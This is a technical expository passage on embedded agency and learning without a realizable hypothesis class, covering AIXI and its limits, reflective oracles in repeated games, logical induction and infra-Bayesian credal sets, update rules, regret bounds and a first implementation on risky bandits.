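In most of the earlier examples, somebody could have fixed the model. Carey's programmers could have corrected the sign error, and an analyst could have added the missing arrow. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that some gaps can't be fixed. An embedded agent is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. Their argument that it can't have a complete model has four steps:

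1. The agent is part of the world.
2. An exact model of the world therefore includes an exact model of the agent.
3. That model can't fit inside the agent, because the part describing the agent would already be as big as the whole agent.
4. So none of the agent's hypotheses is an exact model of the world, and its hypothesis class omits the truth.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast an agent inside its world with somebody playing a video game. The player is outside the game, could in principle hold all of it in mind, and can play without thinking about their own brain. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent in the player's position.

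### AIXI

The most ambitious of these theories is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could generate. AIXI uses a simplicity prior, which gives an ℓ-bit program a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), and follows the Bayes-optimal policy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the AIXI framework today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit.

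AIXI's predictions are good even if no program generates the world. The mixture ξ gives any data x at least w(h) times the probability that hypothesis h gives them, so

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/w(h))

If some 1,000-bit program predicts the world well, AIXI's total extra loss compared with that program is at most about 693 nats, no matter how much data it sees. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes AIXI an ideal forecaster without assuming that the world is computable. But the known optimality results for its actions assume that the true environment is in the class of environments it considers.

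AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it isn't computable itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that no program can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to converge on AIXI's choices. The class of environments AIXI considers therefore excludes any world that contains an AIXI agent, so when two AIXI agents meet, neither has the other in its class. Restricting the class to programs that run quickly makes the agent computable, though *From AGI to ASI* describes such agents as still impractical. The mismatch remains, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more computationally powerful than the environments it considers.

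An obvious repair, having AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else as a single sequence, can fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They use about the simplest environment possible, in which each observation is a copy of the action just taken, and prove that for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy. These sequences are uncomputable, so no hypothesis in the agent's class explains the actions, and this makes its predictions of the observations unreliable too.

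The failure is narrow. Joint AIXI's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. To show the failure, Wyeth and Hutter also had to assume that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

### Does an agent need an exact model?

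The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute for a machine that runs on physical hardware. However, a commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a blog version of part of the same work, objects that a system can plan mail routes overnight and leave the driving to other people. It is then reasonable to treat the planner as outside the world for this one task, as long as its plans don't change the traffic much.

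The third step is weaker, because a model can be much smaller than the thing it describes. A program can contain its own source code, and a few laws plus a starting state might describe a whole universe. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. It can't work out every consequence, because if it could always calculate its next choice before making it, it could then do the opposite and make the calculation wrong.

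Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis. If a Bayesian agent can't calculate that probability, it can't work out how strongly to believe the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true and among those it considers.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* asks when a learner really needs to simulate its hypotheses. The essay relies on *irreflexivity*, the principle that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. The commenter imagines a function that assigns a number to every graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them. The learner considers two hypotheses:

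- The number is the size of the largest set of points that are all joined to each other.
- The number is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined.

No known algorithm calculates either number quickly for every large graph. But the learner can ask about a graph of n points in which every pair is joined. The answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the learner needs only one question to tell which hypothesis is correct. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning depends on the class of hypotheses as a whole, not on how hard each one is to simulate.

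Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme the essay introduces, replies that this is true but mostly immaterial. She finds it extremely implausible that any class could be specified in practice, be feasible to learn, and include an exact description of the real universe. Any two of these are easy to combine. The class of all programs is easy to specify and includes the universe if the universe is computable, but it is infeasible to learn. A class of two hypotheses, one of them exactly true of the universe, might be as easy to learn as the commenter's, but specifying it would require already knowing the truth. The class of biased coins is easy to specify and to learn, but it leaves out almost everything about the universe.

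Kosoy's reply is a plausibility judgement rather than a theorem, but it seems right about exact descriptions of the universe. The commenter's learner can also choose a question that is easy under both hypotheses, which most agents can't do. Even after it identifies the right hypothesis, it can't predict the number for an ordinary large graph. This would be a serious limitation for an agent that has to act on its predictions.

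### A coarse model that is correct

The fourth step infers "the truth is not in the class" from "no exact model of the world", which doesn't always follow. A learner's hypotheses only have to give probabilities for what the learner observes. The class of biased coins leaves out the air, the table and the person who flips the coin, yet one of its members may give exactly the right probabilities for the flips. Rob doesn't need a model of every atom in Alice's hotel to have the right probability that she will like it.

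Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argues that any model that doesn't match the world exactly leads to worse actions, citing the Conant–Ashby theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But in the explanation the comment quotes, an agent counts as a model if its behaviour responds reliably to the obstacles in its way, as a thermostat's does without representing individual molecules.

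A coarse model can be enough when the details it omits affect the observations only as random noise with fixed probabilities. In practice the omitted details usually have some further effect, so even the best coarse model is slightly wrong. The bound on AIXI's loss limits how much this harms prediction. But Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can still go wrong without realizability, including estimates of hidden variables and the identification of causal structure. The earlier safety results depend on both, because the reward parameter θ is a hidden variable and an agent that mistakes what causes what may try to influence the wrong things.

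A coarser model doesn't help when the thing being predicted reacts to the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Even if the map records only whether the road turns left or right, no definite answer can be correct, although either answer is simple enough to represent.

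### Players who model each other

Games often produce this situation. In an assistance game, the person's best choice depends on how the machine will interpret it, and the machine's interpretation depends on how the person chooses. The proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids this circular dependence by having a coordinator choose both policies. Without a coordinator, the person and the machine each have to learn the other's strategy.

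Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work when players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. If each player best-responds to beliefs that contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, then for any ε > 0, play eventually becomes nearly indistinguishable from an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The proof builds on the merging of opinions theorem. Each player's forecasts of the game converge to the truth, and a best response to a nearly correct forecast is nearly a best response to what the others actually do.

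Beliefs that meet the condition are hard to find. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they don't. Suppose each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, starts with an even prior over that probability, and shows heads when indifferent. Ann's best response is then to show the side Bob has shown more often, and Bob's is to show the side Ann has shown less often. Neither rule shows heads with a fixed probability, so each player's best response is outside the set of strategies the other considers possible.

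Ann shows heads 3 times, then tails 7 times, heads 11 times and tails 15 times, while Bob's runs last 1, 5, 9 and 13 rounds. Each player's runs keep growing by 4 rounds. The overall frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, so Ann becomes ever more confident that Bob is tossing a fair coin. Yet if she had expected him to repeat his last move, she would have been wrong only 22 times in rounds 2 through 1,000.

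Ann could add Bob's rule to her class. She would then learn to predict him and win every round, but her new strategy would still be outside Bob's class. If he added that strategy, his best response would change too. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for players in general. Adding strategies to the classes one at a time may never end, so the designer needs a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

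Leike and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma had such a class, but it was tiny. John Nachbar proved that large ones face a conflict. His result covers repeated games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a predictable player does worse. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
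- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose every move the randomised strategy would make with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows the source of the conflict. Suppose Ann wins when the pennies match, and her best response is a deterministic rule. Bob can see all the moves, so he can work out what her rule will do next and show the other side. If the class contains Ann's rule and allows simple changes, it also contains Bob's strategy. Ann should then learn to predict him and start winning, but his strategy beats hers in every round.

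### Reflective oracles

Letting the players randomise in the right way solves this problem. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. Leike and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

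This last provision prevents paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be right. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the random answer.

A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

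(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and asks whether this is above one half. If a is better, the answer is yes, and if b is better, it is no. If they are equally good, the oracle picks for the player, with whatever probabilities keep all its answers consistent. The player's best response is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle. So the class of all such programs contains every computable strategy, and also best responses to beliefs about the whole class. It escapes Nachbar's theorem by lacking the third property, because it contains a randomised strategy that at some point contradicts every deterministic strategy in the class.

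Leike and colleagues focused on players who don't know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where players know the game. They showed that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers. Leike and colleagues' program builds longer and longer tables of answers. At stage k, it lists answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs each program for k steps to check for contradictions. If it can't extend a table consistently, it goes back and tries another. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody running the program can tell whether a given answer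 has settled yet.

A second drawback is that all players must use the same oracle. If Ann's and Bob's oracles break ties differently, Bob's strategy may not be in Ann's class. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. In other cases, assuming that the truth is in the class largely amounts to assuming that everyone breaks ties in the same way.

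The ties also have to be exact. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that when small random amounts are added to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, players almost never find two actions exactly equally good. They therefore don't randomise, and they fail either to predict each other or to act rationally on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but it relies on an exactness that is hard to expect of real machines.

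Even with the oracle, players who don't know the game can get stuck, like the learner that never opens the door. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could do much better, but under its prior, any change of strategy would almost certainly bring zero reward forever. Players who use Thompson sampling, by contrast, converge to an approximate equilibrium even in games they don't know.

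### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles were designed for agents that model one another. With access to one, AIXI can also consider environments as powerful as itself, and Wyeth and Hutter regard this version as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Its main limitation, which they consider serious, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improving itself.

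This agent still keeps its own policy separate from the environment it models. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by making each hypothesis a whole *universe*, which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The hypothesis class must contain every computable universe, as well as universes containing agents like this one that reason about the same class. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a class in two ways, one extending reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the reflective universal inductor. They developed the second partly because a reflective oracle can assign arbitrary probabilities to the output of a program that never finishes, and these probabilities then enter the agent's predictions.

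An agent that predicts itself can learn about others from its own choices. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so the agent expects to do better by cooperating. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the copy's will defect. A prior that favours short programs makes the first agent's reasoning natural, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents.

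But accurate self-knowledge can also make it harder to choose. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the action has probability zero, and its expected reward given that action is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant give another example, in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money. If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic anything follows from the false assumption that it takes the $10. The agent can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

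Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Including one hypothesis that the universe is completely random is enough. But the problem of untested beliefs remains. In the general setting, where agents may be unsure how rewards work, they prove that any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs that the agents' experience never contradicts.

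### Logical induction

All these constructions give the agent enough computing power to know everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent smaller than its world lacks that power, so it must assign probabilities to facts it could deduce but hasn't yet. Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about such facts *logical uncertainty*. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the obvious Bayesian approach, which is to start with a prior over mathematical statements and update on whatever gets proved. The theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the agent's beliefs can change wildly as it sees more proofs.

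*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, drops the requirement that the truth be in the class. Its reasoner works like a market, setting a price between 0 and 1 each day for every mathematical claim. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. A *trader* is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices and whose daily running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if, judged by what has been proved so far, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

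For example, suppose the reasoner assigns a price of 0.5 to each claim that the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is a 7, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If about one in ten of these claims turns out to be true, a trader who sells shares gains 0.4 per share on average. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 0.1 long before it can calculate the digits. It needs a different price only if some quick method predicts the digits better.

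Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. It considers more and more traders, and each day sets prices at which their combined orders can make almost no profit. It also handles self-reference, in that its prices for claims of the form "this claim's price today is below 0.5" converge to 0.5, much as a reflective oracle answers a paradoxical question at random.

As in agnostic learning, the guarantee is relative to a class of competitors, and here the competitors are weaker than the reasoner. The traders have to be fast, while the known logical inductor is far too slow to use. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argues that this is typical of ideal theories of rationality. They start with the strategies a real agent could carry out, then recommend searching over all of them, which no real agent could do. A strong chess player may make similar moves to someone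 who consults every chess player in the world, but the similarity doesn't explain why the player is strong.

Another commenter replies that searching every possible chess game is also impossible, yet searching a few moves ahead and evaluating the resulting positions works well. The first commenter answers that many infinite series converge to π, but only some give good approximations after a few terms. They all have the same limit, so the limit can't explain the difference. This seems a fair point about any theorem that holds only in the limit. Demski and Garrabrant defend their approach by saying that they want to understand embedded reasoning, not to run these algorithms. Knowing that mutual prediction and beliefs about one's own beliefs needn't lead to contradictions is useful for that purpose. A designer with a particular machine would still need a guarantee that holds for the machine's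 actual computing power and the time it has to learn.

Logical induction also leaves out the choice of actions. Its traders keep prices accurate by betting on claims that eventually get settled. If Rob never books a certain hotel, the question of whether Alice would have liked it may never be settled, and then no trader can collect on a bet about it.

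## Infra-Bayesianism: guarantees without a complete model

A logical inductor doesn't need a true hypothesis, but it only makes forecasts. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents that also have to act. An agent inside its world can't have a complete model of it, so the theory allows each hypothesis to describe only part of the world.

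*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives the example of an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0". A Bayesian agent can't use this hypothesis as it stands, because it leaves half of the bits open and a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit. The agent could add that the other bits are fair coin flips, but the enlarged hypothesis is false if those bits come from a process too complex for the agent to represent. In infra-Bayesianism, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every other bit is 0, and it is true if the real distribution is anywhere in that set.

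### Credal sets and lower expectations

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them, and closed means that the set includes its limits. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. Uncertainty of this kind is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. If f is the reward that a plan yields, the agent values the plan by its *lower expectation* over the credal set κ,

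E_κ[f] = min E_μ[f], where the minimum runs over all μ in κ,

and chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. Requiring the set to be closed and convex makes no difference to these values, because adding averages and limits never changes the smallest expected value.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value $100 bets on red and on black from the second urn equally, but value both less than a $100 bet on the first urn. No single probability of red explains this. The two bets on the second urn always pay $100 between them, so a Bayesian who values them equally must value each at $50, the same as a bet on the first urn. But if a person's credal set allows any probability of red between 40% and 60%,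 each bet on the second urn has a lower expectation (the minimum expected value over the set) of $40, while a bet on the first is still worth $50.

This person would do better by letting a fair coin pick the colour. They would then win half the time whatever the urn contains, so the bet would be worth $50. An agent with a credal set can sometimes do better by randomising than by making the best fixed choice, while a Bayesian never can.

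Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst distribution in the set. Murphy doesn't have to exist; Kosoy describes the opponent in this kind of decision theory as a mathematical representation of aversion to risks that the agent can't quantify.

An infra-Bayesian agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true can put an ordinary prior over several hypotheses, each of which is a credal set. It values a plan by averaging the plan's lower expectations under these sets, weighted by the prior. So it assumes the worst within each hypothesis, but not about which hypothesis is true.

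### Two questions and an opponent

A betting example shows what a credal set can do that a single distribution can't. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, A and B. The answer to each is "yes" with probability one half, independently of the other. Omega chooses one question to ask, and the player can bet on "yes" or "no" or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and an incorrect one loses 1. Omega is very good at predicting both the answers and the player's bets.

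Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet doesn't influence the answer or Omega's choice of question. He has one joint distribution over the two answers and that choice. Whatever this distribution is, once Omega has asked a question, either "yes" or "no" has probability at least one half. Betting on the more likely answer then has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so Bob always bets.

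But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question, and asks one that he would get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which has a probability of ¼. His expected result is

¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475.

If Bob noticed his losses and changed his answers, Omega would predict that too. To avoid losing, he would have to believe that the way he bets affects whether he is right.

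Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution in which the two answers are fair and independent, and it allows Omega to choose the question in any way at all. Suppose she plans to bet "yes" on whichever question comes up. Her set includes this distribution:

| Answers to A and B | Probability | Omega asks | Result for Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | ¼ | A | +1.1 |
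| Yes, no | ¼ | B | −1 |
| No, yes | ¼ | A | −1 |
| No, no | ¼ | A | −1 |

Her expected result is again −0.475, and the set contains a similar distribution for every other way of betting on both questions. If she plans to bet on only one question, Omega can choose to ask that question only when she would be wrong, and she loses 0.5 on average. Refusing to bet gives her 0 under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

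If Ingrid had a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she could toss it to choose her answer. She would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain 0.05 on average. Bob would gain the same by tossing it, but he would see no reason to. Diffractor and Vanessa restrict their agents to deterministic policies, partly because an agent inside its world can't assume it has a source of randomness that nothing else can observe or affect. To randomise, the agent has to use a random number generator in the environment, and the generator may be biased or insecure.

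### Updating without forgetting the other branches

The obvious way to learn from an observation would be to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set. This can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, a fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, which give these rewards:

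| | Heads, says "heads" | Heads, says "tails" | Tails, says "heads" | Tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is at least as good as saying "heads" in both environments, so the agent only has to decide what to say if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, a plan to say "tails" after heads is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. A plan to say "heads" is worth 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The worst case is 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent plans to say "tails".

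Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent applies Bayes' rule in each environment separately, either word is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both words then have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan. The update has discarded the value the agent would have received if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in the first environment but only 0.25 in the second, which made the second environment the worse one for a plan to say "heads".

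The remedy is to store this value. An *affine measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, neither of them negative. It values a reward function f at

λE_μ[f] + b.

An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures that meets certain conditions, and the lower expectation of f is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it. (The general theory also uses measures with negative parts, but these matter only in intermediate steps.)

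Let L equal 1 on every history that fits the observation and 0 on every other history. Let g be the reward that the agent would have received on the histories it has now ruled out, and write μ(f) for the expected value of f under μ. The update changes each affine measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The agent keeps the probability of the histories that are still possible and adds the expected reward from all the others to the offset. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively.

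In the coin example, both environments start with λ = 1 and b = 0. After heads, half the probability remains in each, and the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75 in the two environments, and saying "heads" is worth 1 and 0.25, the same as before the toss. After rescaling, the lower expectation is 0.5 for "tails" and 0 for "heads", so the agent sticks to its plan.

The offsets are necessary because the worst environment for a plan depends on all of the plan's branches together. An agent that forgot the other branches could prepare for one environment after heads and a different one after tails, although it is only ever in one of them. The agent's best answer after heads even depends on what it would have said after tails. If it had planned to say "heads" in both cases, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and the lower expectation before rescaling would be 0.25 for "heads"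 and 0 for "tails".

If the set contains only one probability distribution μ, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The offset after the update is a constant, c = μ((1 − L)g). A reward function f is worth μ(Lf) + c, a constant reward of 0 is worth c and a constant reward of 1 is worth μ(L) + c. The rescaled value of f is therefore

(μ(Lf) + c − c) / (μ(L) + c − c) = μ(Lf) / μ(L),

which is the ordinary expected value of f given the observation. The offset cancels out because there is only one. When a set has several members with different offsets, no single subtraction can remove them all.

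An agent with a prior over several hypotheses updates each of them in this way, then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference in expected value, under that hypothesis, between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 on the histories that remain. For a single distribution, this difference is μ(L), the probability of the observation, so the weights also follow Bayes' rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy and Appel's main addition was to combine it with reinforcement learning theory.

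### Environments that respond to a policy

In *Newcomb's problem*, a predictor fills boxes according to the choice it expects an agent to make, much as Omega chose a question by predicting the player's bet. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this problem as a test. The transparent box always holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

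The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads this policy before filling the box. The agent's expected payoff is

10 · (p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + (1 − p).

This rises with p if α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. A causal decision theory agent still takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every accuracy in the simulation. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that compared whole policies by this formula would have done as well.

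Diffractor and Vanessa have a more general method, which they call the Nirvana trick. It represents a predictor by a set of ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction built in. If the agent ever does something other than what the environment predicts, it receives an extremely high reward, called Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are two environments:

| Built-in prediction | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
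|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | Nirvana |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, and so always picks the environment with the correct prediction. The lower expectation is 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

The trick can fail if a wrong prediction prevents the agent from ever disproving it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will take a stranded traveller to the city only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. If the driver predicts a refusal, the traveller dies in the desert and never gets the chance to pay. For such cases, the theory has a more general form, which assigns an infradistribution directly to each policy but is harder to turn into a practical algorithm.

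### What the agent can learn

A way to represent beliefs isn't yet a guarantee that the agent will learn anything. Kosoy's thesis proves one for *bandits*, problems in which an agent chooses one of several options, called arms, in each of N rounds. A hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) of outcome distributions to every arm x. In each round, nature picks any distribution from the credal set of the chosen arm. Its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows which reward r goes with which arm and outcome, but it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret if H is true is

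N · max min E[r] − min E[r₁ + … + r_N].

In the first term, the maximum runs over the arms and the minimum over the distributions in H(x). In the second, the minimum runs over everything nature could do that is consistent with H. The benchmark is therefore the reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known H. This may be much less than the reward of the arm that would actually have given the highest reward.

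Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected combined number of trips to the beach and cinema are both unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema trips can change unpredictably from day to day, perhaps in response to the lights. The city needs to learn only the two constants, and it treats the split as chosen by Murphy, an adversary who picks the worst case.

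The algorithm in the thesis keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes allow it to narrow the list considerably. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic within each one. The agent either earns a high reward or learns that its optimism was unjustified.

Under the thesis's assumptions, regret over N rounds grows roughly as the square root of N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round is therefore about a tenth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100. Regret grows only as the logarithm of N if there is a gap between the hypotheses, meaning that an arm chosen based on a wrong hypothesis produces outcomes clearly different from those the hypothesis allows.

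One assumption is that each credal set is defined by equations, such as "the expected total number of trips is 5,000", rather than inequalities, such as "the expected total is at least 5,000". Kosoy shows that for one family of hypotheses defined by inequalities in D dimensions, the average regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions, this bound is N^0.9, so the agent learns extremely slowly even though the family is simple to describe.

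Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a broader framework. A model M again assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. An environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, the distribution of the next observation is in M(a). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward function is known. Write f^M(a) for the smallest expected reward that M allows for a. The regret of a policy π over T rounds is

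REG(π, M, T) = max ( T · max f^M(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] ),

where the outer maximum runs over all environments consistent with M.

Several models can be true of the same environment. Suppose one action yields an average reward of at least 0.4, another yields at least 0.7, and the class contains a separate model for each fact. An algorithm with low regret for every model must earn an average of nearly 0.7 or more, because its regret must be low even for the most favourable true model. But if a third action yields 0.9 and no model in the class describes it, the guarantee does not require the algorithm to find it. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark partly because regret against a stricter one, the best fixed policy in hindsight, must grow exponentially with episode length in some environments of this kind.

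The algorithm estimates what each action will lead to, then chooses actions that keep regret low for all the models that its current estimate can't rule out. The estimator works like a prediction market, an idea taken partly from work on logical induction. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. The bettors' total wealth stays constant, so none can profit forever, and the forecasts must eventually agree with every true model.

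However, a forecast can agree with a true model and still be too high. If the model only requires an arm's reward to be at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 agrees with the model in every round but is always 0.1 too high. The market therefore has one more bettor, who profits whenever the forecast reward exceeds the reward the agent receives.

For a finite class of |H| models, the total error of the forecasts relative to any true model is at most ln(2|H|/δ) with probability 1 − δ, where each round's error is a squared distance between distributions. With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12 for a thousand models and 19 for a million. Adding partial hypotheses therefore requires little extra data, even if it takes much more computation.

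Appel and Kosoy also apply their method to episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent moves between a finite number of states and the environment picks each transition from a credal set. Regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, which improves on an earlier bound with an exponent of two thirds. Every episode starts afresh, so a bad action can't ruin later episodes. The bandit results have a similar limitation, because each arm's credal set stays the same whatever the agent did before. Neither result helps the learner in the earlier example decide whether to open a door that may lead to a pit.

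### The first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corners of each set of affine measures, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. They first checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian agent when it has only one affine measure, and the two agents' results matched exactly in four bandit problems.

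Their main experiment has two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for the order of the arms but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability for the risky world. These are the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently valued most:

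| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull loses 10 on average and gains 0.4 over the other arm, so its regret is 9.6. The typical infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the trapped arm once, learned that it gave the higher reward, and avoided it from then on. The Bayesian with the bad prior expected an average loss from the trap of only 0.1 per pull (1% of 10), less than the 0.4 it gained. Each pull without a catastrophe slightly raised the probability it assigned to the world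 being safe. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

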